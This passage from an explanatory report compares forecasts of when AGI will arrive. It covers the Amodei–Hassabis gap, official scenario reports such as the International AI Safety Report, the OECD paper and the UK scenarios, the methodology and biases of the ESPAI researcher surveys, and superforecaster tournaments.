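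Hassabis and Amodei both think AI may struggle with scientific work that is hard to check, though Amodei's doubt is small. Hassabis said at Davos that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, whereas a chemist may have to run an experiment. He thought coming up with a good question or theory was harder still, and that "one or two missing ingredients" might stand in the way. Amodei's main technical doubt is also about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. He gave about a 5% chance that this problem would delay powerful AI beyond ten years, and another 5% chance that upheavals would, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories. He says that models trained on checkable tasks are already getting better at tasks that are harder to check.

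Amodei attributed his disagreement with Hassabis over dates to "how fast you close the loop on coding", meaning how soon AI can write code and do research well enough to speed up the creation of the next AI, which then speeds up the one after. At Davos he said models might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. In February he estimated that coding models were making work at Anthropic 15–20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. Hassabis called the full loop "an unknown". He thought it could work in coding and mathematics but might require AGI first in messier fields. He also thought physical hardware could slow it down.

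So Hassabis's view also allows for an early date. If AI speeds up its own development enough, the missing capabilities may arrive quickly. Otherwise, he expects the field to need separate progress on world models and continual learning.

#### How many years apart are they?

Most of the difference between the leaders' forecasts disappears when they are compared at the same percentile. Amodei told Patel that his hunch of one to two years, or maybe one to three, was "more like a 50/50 thing", which puts his median between early 2028 and early 2029. He also gave a 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years, and later in the same interview said 95% or 99%. In the table, "the end of the decade" means the end of 2030.

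| Forecasts compared | Amodei | Hassabis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges given at Davos, January 2026 | 1–2 years | 5–10 years | 3–9 years |
| 50% chance, January and February 2026 | Early 2028 to early 2029 | End of 2030 | About 2–3 years |
| Most recent range for each | Early 2028 to early 2029 (February) | Late 2028 to late 2029 (October) | About 8 months |

Definitions could account for some or all of the two to three years in the second row. Amodei's Nobel-level standard already includes much of the scientific ability that Hassabis asks for. The clearest difference is that Amodei's powerful AI can operate robots but does not depend on anyone having built good ones. If robotics lags two or three years behind intellectual work, the two men hardly disagreed even in January, but if there is no lag, they disagreed by the full two to three years. Neither has forecast the other's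 milestone, so nobody can say much more precisely how far apart they were.

The eight months in the last row are less reliable, because Amodei may have changed his mind since February. He probably hasn't moved his date later, since in September he called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. Hassabis is forecasting something harder, so he may by now expect powerful AI as soon as Amodei does, or sooner.

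Hassabis and Amodei would both prefer a later date. Hassabis said at Davos that a slightly slower pace would be better for the world, and Amodei said he wished they had five to ten years. Amodei didn't think companies could slow down while rivals in other countries kept going. Both forecasts therefore assume no agreement to slow down, so different assumptions about a slowdown don't explain why their dates differ.

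### Did a consensus break down?

In early 2026 The Atlantic reported that the leaders of the main AI companies had "fairly similar forecasts" less than two years earlier, with AGI arriving by the late 2020s. "Now the consensus is gone", it wrote, in a passage quoted by Briefly. It reported that Amodei and Musk spoke of the end of 2026, Hassabis said AGI might take another decade, and Altman said it had already gone by.

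The leaders had disagreed well before that. In 2025 TIME reported that Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years and called this "rather pessimistic" by the industry's standards. The same article reported that Altman predicted AGI within President Trump's second term and that Amodei said it could come as early as 2026. Hassabis's "another decade" in 2026 was therefore the late end of a range he had already given, and at Davos he said his timeline hadn't changed. Musk was an outlier in 2024, when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. Altman's position had changed, mainly because he changed what he counted as AGI.

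In 2024 and 2025, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk seem to have loosely agreed that AGI had a good chance of arriving by about 2030, and they still did when The Atlantic announced the end of the consensus. The magazine had a stronger case when it argued that the scattered dates showed how vague the terms were.

By October 2026, the leaders of the largest American laboratories agreed more closely on dates than they had when The Atlantic's article came out. Hassabis was predicting 2028 or 2029, and OpenAI was still aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. 程 reports that Musk had repeatedly predicted AI would overtake the smartest people in 2026 or 2027, and he expected it to surpass people in every field by 2028. These are different milestones, however, and LeCun never adopted similar dates.

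The gap between company leaders and outsiders depends heavily on which leader one picks, and when. The median forecast on Metaculus was 2030 when The Decoder reported on one of Hassabis's earlier interviews. Hassabis's own 50% date in January 2026 was also about 2030, so a comparison based on him would have found almost no gap, while one based on Musk would have found a gap of several years.

Amodei and Hassabis both had access to unreleased models in January, but they gave different dates. Their access could still be informative, because each of them sees mainly his own company's work. Amodei reasons from engineers at Anthropic who have stopped writing code, and Hassabis from laboratory science, where experiments take time. Their dates were closer by October, but the public had also seen much better models by then, so inside information may have had little to do with the change.

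## What government and international reports say

None of the main official assessments of 2026 gives a date for AGI. They describe several ways AI could develop by 2030, mostly without indicating which is most likely. In the fastest scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work by 2030, which is roughly what Amodei and Musk predict.

### Stall, slow, continue or accelerate

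Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that by 2030 "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically" if AI begins to speed up AI research. They added that "there is little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely." Governments commissioned this series of reports after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England.

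The Safety Report's detailed scenarios come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set out four, and Bengio and colleagues matched each to a precedent:

- Progress could stall, as it did for passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
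- It could slow, like the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones.
- It could continue, like Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades.
- It could accelerate, like DNA sequencing, where new methods kept replacing old ones between 2000 and 2020.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios, made with the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the most advanced models. The scenarios cover three levels of AI ability, and those that share a level differ in what happens to jobs, security and the economy.

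| Pace to 2030 | OECD paper, February 2026 | UK scenarios, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Not included |
| Slows | AI does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Continues | AI does many professional computer tasks that take people a month | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks |
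| Accelerates | AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In the British scenario, AI that keeps improving at its current pace will match most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. Many people would call that AGI, and it is close to what Shane Legg means by "minimal AGI". The OECD's equivalent scenario describes weaker AI, which would still be poor at learning on the job. The British assessment used newer evidence but also a different scale, so the two columns don't show how far official opinion moved in four months.

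The top British level describes nearly the same event that the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028. The Government Office for Science doesn't assign it a probability, because estimating likelihoods was "outside the scope" of the work. Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities either. The experts they consulted had "high uncertainty and low confidence in their ability to predict" how fast AI would progress.

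Nobody can work out a median date from scenarios that have no probabilities attached. Someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance by 2030 and someone who gives it 60% could both agree with everything in the OECD paper. Treating the scenarios as equally likely doesn't help, because the result depends on how they are counted. The fastest case would get a 25% chance in the OECD's version, and either 20% or 33% in the British one, depending on whether one counts scenarios or levels of ability.

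### Why the authors don't give a date

More than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Safety Report. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior academics, to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and to reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers had the final say, so no government or company could require or veto a date.

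The Safety Report's writers would have struggled to agree on a forecast. They included Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI will change society about as gradually as earlier technologies did, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could rapidly speed up its own development. Both can accept that slow and fast progress are plausible. The writers could have polled themselves and published the range of answers, but their job was to summarise existing research, and Bengio and colleagues list "limited scientific evidence relevant to forecasting" among the main gaps. The few probabilities in the report come from outside forecasters.

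Even extensive review doesn't catch every inconsistency. In one summary, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but a page later the projection is roughly 3,000-fold if current trends hold. At the current trend of fivefold growth a year, the first figure represents three years of growth and the second represents five. Anyone estimating when AGI will arrive could get quite different answers depending on which figure they used.

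The British scenarios lack probabilities for another reason. In 2023 the Government Office for Science and over 70 experts picked five big uncertainties about AI: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 possible combinations. They discarded those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The experts weren't asked which were most likely, so readers can't infer the odds from the number of optimistic or pessimistic scenarios. The 2026 edition uses the same method and adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

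This suits the intended readers, who are civil servants testing their plans. A department can ask whether its unemployment policy would still work if progress were very fast, without knowing how likely that is. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Their report for RAND doesn't endorse a date either.

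The Government Office for Science goes further and argues that this kind of uncertainty can't be resolved "by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". That is too strong. Probabilities don't remove uncertainty, but they let people compare forecasts and check them later. A government with a limited budget also has to decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario, which depends partly on how likely it thinks each one is.

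The British scenarios also leave out new UK government interventions, because they are meant to test such interventions. They are therefore conditional, like the forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down.

### Months old on publication

Writing and review delay these reports by months, and sometimes by more than a year. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 for their February 2026 paper, and their baseline scores for AI's abilities date from late 2024. The Safety Report uses evidence from before December 2025 and appeared on 3 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The Government Office for Science developed the first British scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025.

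Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report cited a forecast that AI had an even chance of scoring 75% on undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath test by 2030. By July 2026, the best score on FrontierMath was 88%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but AI seems to have reached 75% within five months of the Safety Report's release, if not before.

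The Safety Report relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In late 2025, AI could do 30-minute software tasks about 80% of the time, and that task length had been doubling every seven months. The Safety Report projected that AI would manage software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if this continued.

But the doubling had sped up. The UN panel reported that the time horizon had doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. If the same rate applies at 80% reliability, AI reaches a 40-hour task in spring 2028, whereas doubling every seven months delays that to mid-2029. The Government Office for Science gives figures for tasks that AI completes about half the time: 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. Those two points imply a doubling about every three months, which would bring the 40-hour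 task forward to mid-2027. (Two points are a shaky basis for a trend, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.)

In 2026, the Safety Report's projection was too late because it relied on old data while AI progress was speeding up. If progress had been slowing down, old data would have made the projection too early.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, announced the first "Key Update" to the report's 2025 edition and explained that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. Sarma and colleagues agree that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want governments to track several indicators continuously, including how much AI research is done by AI.

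### The UN panel and AI100

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. In July 2026 the panel wrote that the improvement of AI "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". It added that if the recent trend continued, AI agents would "soon" do tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

That is a shorter wait than the Safety Report's several days by 2030, though the panel said only "soon" and gave no date. The panel also sorted future developments into short, medium and long term without saying how many years each covers. It put self-improving AI in the long term, while Amodei thinks AI could build its own successor by early 2028. Because the panel gave no years, its forecast could differ from his by decades or hardly at all. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

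Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reached a more sceptical judgement in November 2026. AI100 is a long-running project that assesses how AI is developing (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). It judged that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026).

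Scaling means training bigger models with more data and computing power. Limits on scaling should delay AGI if companies have no other way to improve AI, but they do. Bengio and colleagues found that more of the improvement was coming from techniques used after a model's initial training, such as giving it more computing power to work through a problem. They also give an example that supports AI100: OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as its size predicted. So scaling can become poorer value while AI as a whole improves faster. AI did improve faster in the UN panel's data, where the best models gained 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after it on an index that combines about 40 tests.

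Funding could matter more for timelines. The UN panel estimated that leading AI companies were earning about $73 billion a year in 2026, while five large technology companies were investing about $650 billion a year. The difference between these figures isn't the industry's loss, because not all the investment is for AI and the technology companies earn money from AI too. Still, investors are paying for results they haven't yet seen. If they stop, Bengio and colleagues expect training budgets to grow much more slowly, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. AGI could plausibly arrive later than company leaders predict for this reason, although AI100's point about finances doesn't show how likely that is.

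The UN panel, the OECD, the UK government and the Safety Report all describe a wide range of futures, but these views partly reflect the same people's judgement. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and contributed to the OECD paper. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The AI Security Institute worked on the UK government's scenarios and provides staff for the Safety Report.

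### Von der Leyen's "next year"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did adopt an early date in a May 2025 speech about the EU's budget. *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI* quotes her as saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

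Critics asked the Commission what von der Leyen's claim was based on. After what they called a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. This account comes from the scientists' open letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). In the letter, the scientists called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

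The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the letter on 10 November 2025 with 73 signatures (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, check companies' marketing claims and seek impartial evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). The council accused her of coming close to enabling a speculative bubble (The National, 2025). A week later, more than 200 people had signed (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025).

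The scientists had a good point about the evidence, because all three executives had a financial interest in the answer and the Commission could also have consulted forecasters or surveys of researchers. Von der Leyen also picked the early end of what the executives had said when she set an expectation for 2026. Amodei had given 2026 or 2027 in January 2025, and Altman had said only that AGI would probably arrive before 2029.

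But the letter also called her statement "inaccurate", and that criticism has held up less well. "Approach human reasoning" is vague and much easier to satisfy than "powerful AI". By July 2026 the UN panel had listed "expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science" among the abilities AI had gained. The best models answered about 95% of questions correctly on a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023. The letter also faulted the executives' claims for lacking "formal proof", which no forecast can have.

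Von der Leyen's prediction turned out fairly well, but it is not independent support for the executives' dates, because anyone who cited both the Commission and Amodei in 2025 would have been counting Amodei's view twice. Early dates can also affect policies that don't mention them. Shrishak and Birhane point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" but gives no year in the passage they quote.

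### Later, or only less specific?

Official reports are less specific and less confident than the executives, but they don't predict a later date. Nothing in the Safety Report, the OECD paper or the British scenarios contradicts Hassabis's estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

The OECD's scenarios are harder to reconcile with forecasts that sound certain. In three of the four, AI still doesn't match people across cognitive work by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues call all four plausible, without specifying a probability. But if each of those three has at least a 10% chance, human-level AI by 2030 has at most a 70% chance. That is consistent with Amodei's even odds of powerful AI by early 2028 to early 2029, though perhaps not with his "very strong chance" within a few years. It conflicts with Anthropic's unqualified statement that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029, and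 with Musk's claim that AI will surpass people in every field by 2028 at the latest.

The low end of official projections for AI progress has been rising. In the OECD's slowest scenario, current methods hit fundamental limits soon after 2025. By July 2026 the UN panel saw no slowdown, and none of the British scenarios from June included a stall. AI progress could still stall later, but at a higher level of capability than the OECD described.

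## Surveys of AI researchers

Official reports don't give a date for AGI, but surveys of AI researchers do. The best-known result, from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, almost 20 years after Amodei's 50% date. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to outdo people at every task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to judge when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so a researcher who expected a war over Taiwan to delay AI should have left that delay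 out of their forecast.

### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, rather than choosing experts by reputation. Until 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal.

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total, but about 1,600 of the messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The organisers offered each person $50, based on a pilot with about 2,000 authors that compared paying people with not paying them.

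This method makes it hard for the organisers to pick people who agree with them. It also gives a student with one paper on image recognition the same weight as someone who trains the largest models. The respondents are a reasonable guide to what the field thinks, but most have probably never used a model before its release, so they are not a good guide to what people inside the leading companies can see.

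AI Impacts assigns most of its survey questions to a random share of respondents. The question about HLMI was answered by 1,714 people. Another 774 answered a similar question about automating every occupation, and the combined median forecast of this second group was 2116.

### Turning three answers into a curve

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years.

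AI Impacts then fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve rises smoothly from zero towards 100%. Only two numbers control its shape, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and the software finds the curve that misses them by the least overall.

Some of the gamma curves fit respondents' answers poorly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows one respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the result for the whole group hardly changed.

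The last step is to combine the curves. For every year, AI Impacts takes the mean of all the respondents' probabilities, and the median date is the year when that mean reaches 50%. Taking the middle probability instead can give a different date. Suppose only three researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, had answered:

| Chance of HLMI by the end of | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
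| 2030 | 90% | 10% | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| 2040 | 98% | 30% | 22% | 50% | 30% |
| 2050 | 99% | 50% | 31% | 60% | 50% |

The mean reaches 50% in 2040, and the middle answer reaches it in 2050. A headline writer could use the same three answers to present either year as "what researchers expect". The years differ because Ana's confidence raises the mean in the early years but doesn't affect the middle answer.

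Averaging people's dates instead of their probabilities works badly because there is no limit to how late a date can be. Among the 2023 respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

Adamczewski prefers the middle probability to the mean, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. In the real data, the two methods put the 50% date for HLMI at about the same time. They differ more in the early years, where the mean gives higher probabilities. (His own headline date of 2073 is much later mainly because he pools the HLMI answers with those about automating every occupation.)

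That affects the other widely quoted result from 2023, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. A mean can reach 10% because everyone thinks there is a small chance or because a few people are nearly certain, and here it wasn't only because of those few. The typical respondent asked for the year when the chance would reach 10% said 2028, while the typical respondent asked for a probability gave 10% by 2033. The 2027 date is therefore at the early end of typical answers.

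### A 13-year jump

| Round | Venues | 50% chance of HLMI by | Wait at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2 | 2060 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 24 years |

The median date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years over about the next 15 months. The 10% date moved less, from 2029 to 2027. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and public discussion of AI changed a great deal.

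The jump doesn't seem to come from surveying different people. The 2022 survey had only 738 respondents, all from the two original conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a hit song or building a payment website, moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 such tasks got earlier and 11 got later, with an average change of one year. Many of these tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. Of the 18 tasks also forecast in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though the forecast date for AI being able to do every task had moved 14 years earlier by 2023.

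One possible reason is that researchers base their HLMI forecasts on a general sense of how fast the field is moving, which ChatGPT changed, rather than on forecasts for individual tasks. If so, the jump reflects their confidence in AI more than any new analysis of what remains to be done.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and got answers from 1,580 researchers. It had not published the results by the end of October 2025, when it described them as "coming soon". *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which it published later, describes advanced AI in its headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that researchers' forecasts have moved closer to the executives' dates, but the headline gives no year, so it doesn't show by how much.

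### Researchers who agree with the executives

A single median does not show how widely opinions vary. In 2023, among the people who gave probabilities for HLMI, about one in seven gave the low figure or less, and about one in seven gave the high figure or more.

| HLMI within | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (2033) | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 years (2043) | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| 40 years (2063) | 10% | 50% | 95% |

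Some researchers thought HLMI would almost certainly arrive by 2063, and others thought it almost certainly wouldn't. Averaging their answers gives a moderate forecast that few of them held.

Researchers who gave years instead of probabilities were just as divided. Their median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years (2043), but about one in seven said seven years or less (2030 or earlier). In January 2026, Hassabis also gave 2030 as his 50% date, for a milestone no harder than HLMI. The executives' dates were therefore unusual among researchers in 2023, but hundreds of published researchers would probably have given similar dates if AI Impacts had asked all respondents for a year.

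The charts in the ESPAI papers can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The narrow band around the average curve is a margin of error for the average, so it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. Adamczewski calculated that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

### Doubts about scaling and self-improvement

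In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

The question did not ask for a date, although people often cite the result as evidence that researchers expect AGI late. Hassabis thinks AGI will need new ideas as well as scaling, and he still expects it within a few years. Someone who agrees with the 76% could also expect it by 2030 if they think the new ideas will come quickly. The result counts more against Amodei's forecast, which relies on the current trend continuing, but how much more depends on what counts as a current approach. Companies have changed their methods considerably since early 2025, and a respondent might have classed some of those changes as scaling and others as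 new ideas.

ESPAI respondents were divided on another assumption behind the early dates, that AI will speed up its own development. In 2023 AI Impacts presented 299 of them with the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly right, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely. Amodei relies on a weaker claim, that AI that writes code well will help speed up AI development before it can do all research. But a researcher who rejects the stronger argument has less reason to expect AI progress to accelerate, and so less reason to give an early date.

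### People who work on AI safety

A group chosen for its concern about advanced AI gave much earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 people connected with the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, agreed to make their survey answers public. For the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, the middle half of their answers fell between about 2032 and 2037, 10 to 15 years before ESPAI's 2047. For a 25% chance, the middle half fell between about 2028 and 2032.

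It's hard to say why the two surveys differ so much. The safety leaders answered more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal, and their definition of AGI was easier to meet than HLMI. They are also self-selected, much as company founders are, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to make a career of preparing for it. Many of them know one another, so their close agreement isn't strong evidence.

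Even so, at least three-quarters of them put their 50% date later than Amodei and Hassabis did at the start of 2026. Worrying about AI and following it closely evidently did not lead most of them to adopt the companies' dates.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which the median date for human-level AI also depended on the group asked, ranging from 2040 to 2050. Human-level AI was defined as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than ESPAI's. Sarma and colleagues use that older definition when they report the ESPAI results, which makes 2047 look like a forecast for an easier milestone than the one respondents were given.

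### Can researchers forecast AI?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack forecasting skill and may not know much about the non-technical factors that affect progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because predictions can't be scored until it arrives. The company leaders lack a track record for the same reason.

The survey contains good evidence that its answers are unstable. People asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a combined answer of 2040, 17 years away. People asked for the chance of HLMI by certain years gave answers that together put the 50% point at 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the difference can't come from who answered. That difference is larger than the whole shift in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

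AI Impacts has kept using both question formats so that it can measure this effect and average over it. Averaging is sensible, but the result still depends on the formats used, and the 2047 date would have been earlier or later with only one of them. The change between rounds is more reliable than the date because AI Impacts used the same two formats each time, and the shift was statistically significant among the people who named years.

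Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that technical expertise can't settle when transformative AI will arrive. They think people disagree mainly because they make different long-run assumptions about technology, with some expecting past growth to continue and others expecting each technology to level off. Machine-learning researchers have no special training in the history of technology. But this argument applies better to forecasts for 2060 than to ones for 2028, because knowing which methods are working and what is still going wrong helps a lot over two years.

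A University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and did not ask for forecasts. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team did not value the answers for their "predictive power". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, defends asking researchers for dates. She argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

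Unreliable forecasts could be wrong in either direction, so none of this shows that the researchers' dates are too late. Todd's scoring of recent forecasts is some evidence that they are, because AI experts underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026, though by less than superforecasters and the public did. But forecasts of HLMI don't necessarily share that error.

### The 85% who didn't answer

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarises the 2023 results. One reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Only 15% of the researchers invited responded.

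AI Impacts has several replies:

- A 15% response is normal for a survey this large. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but suggested about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. The University College London survey got 4%.
- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- About 95% of those who started reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about human extinction.
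- Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else.

These are good replies to the criticism AI Impacts hears most, that worried researchers exaggerated the risk, but they are less convincing about dates. An invitation to discuss "the future of AI progress" doesn't reveal that the survey asks about extinction, but it may still attract enthusiasts, who Karnofsky worried are more likely to answer such surveys. The check on seniority is also less convincing about dates. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and the comparison AI Impacts published shows that they held similar views about very bad outcomes, but not whether they held similar views about when HLMI would arrive.

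One check does concern dates, and it suggests that the published median is slightly too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did, but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average. Sarma and colleagues mention another selection effect, which is that people who think AI has great potential are more likely to become AI researchers. That would make the whole field's dates too early, even if everyone responded. Nobody has measured how large the two effects are, so it isn't clear which way the median is biased.

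### Two years without new dates

The most serious problem with the researchers' dates is that they are old. Grace and colleagues collected the answers that produced the 2047 estimate in October 2023, and a journal published the paper in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues were still using the estimate in April 2026. Even the newest large survey to ask researchers for dates, the 1,580-person round, is now two years old.

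AI has changed a lot in that time. At the rate the UN panel reported, AI's time horizon grew more than 16-fold between December 2024 and July 2026. By 2023, just over a year of news had made the researchers' median 13 years earlier. We can't assume that researchers still think what they thought in 2023, but subtracting another 13 or 26 years for the time since then would also be wrong.

AI researchers' attitudes towards the pace of development may have shifted. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38% preferred faster progress. However, the questions and samples differed, and researchers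 can want to slow AI down without having changed their forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

The survey's forecasts look closer to what company leaders were saying in 2023. OpenAI then called it only "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and a typical ESPAI respondent's 10% chance of HLMI in the same period is consistent with that. Musk's guess of the end of 2025, made six months after the survey, is much further from its forecasts.

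## Panels of experts and superforecasters

In 2023 AI Impacts offered everyone it surveyed the same $50, so nobody earned more by being right. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, awards its panelists prizes for accuracy and asks them to write down their reasons. In spring 2026 the median expert on its main AI panel gave 2050 as the year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts weren't sure it would, and allowing for their doubt moves the median date to about 2057.

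### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced the first AI timelines for which superforecasters had a financial incentive to be accurate. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Over four stages, they discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. Because a forecast for 2060 can't be scored until then, the organisers rewarded people on long-range questions for predicting what other forecasters would say.

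Participants forecast when "advanced AI" would exist, defined as a single system that could pass for human in a two-hour conversation with someone trying to catch it out, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game from 100 hours of play or less. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median as 2060, with a 5% chance that it would arrive by 2035 and a 5% chance that it would take until after 2120. The experts' median was 2046. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question, and only nine of the experts specialised in AI. By the end of the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates had narrowed by 38%, while the spread of the AI specialists' dates had widened by 35%.

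In a questionnaire after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. About 26% of them gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072, so some of them must have changed their answer when the question changed.

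The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the short-range questions, though both groups underestimated AI progress.

### Who sits on LEAP

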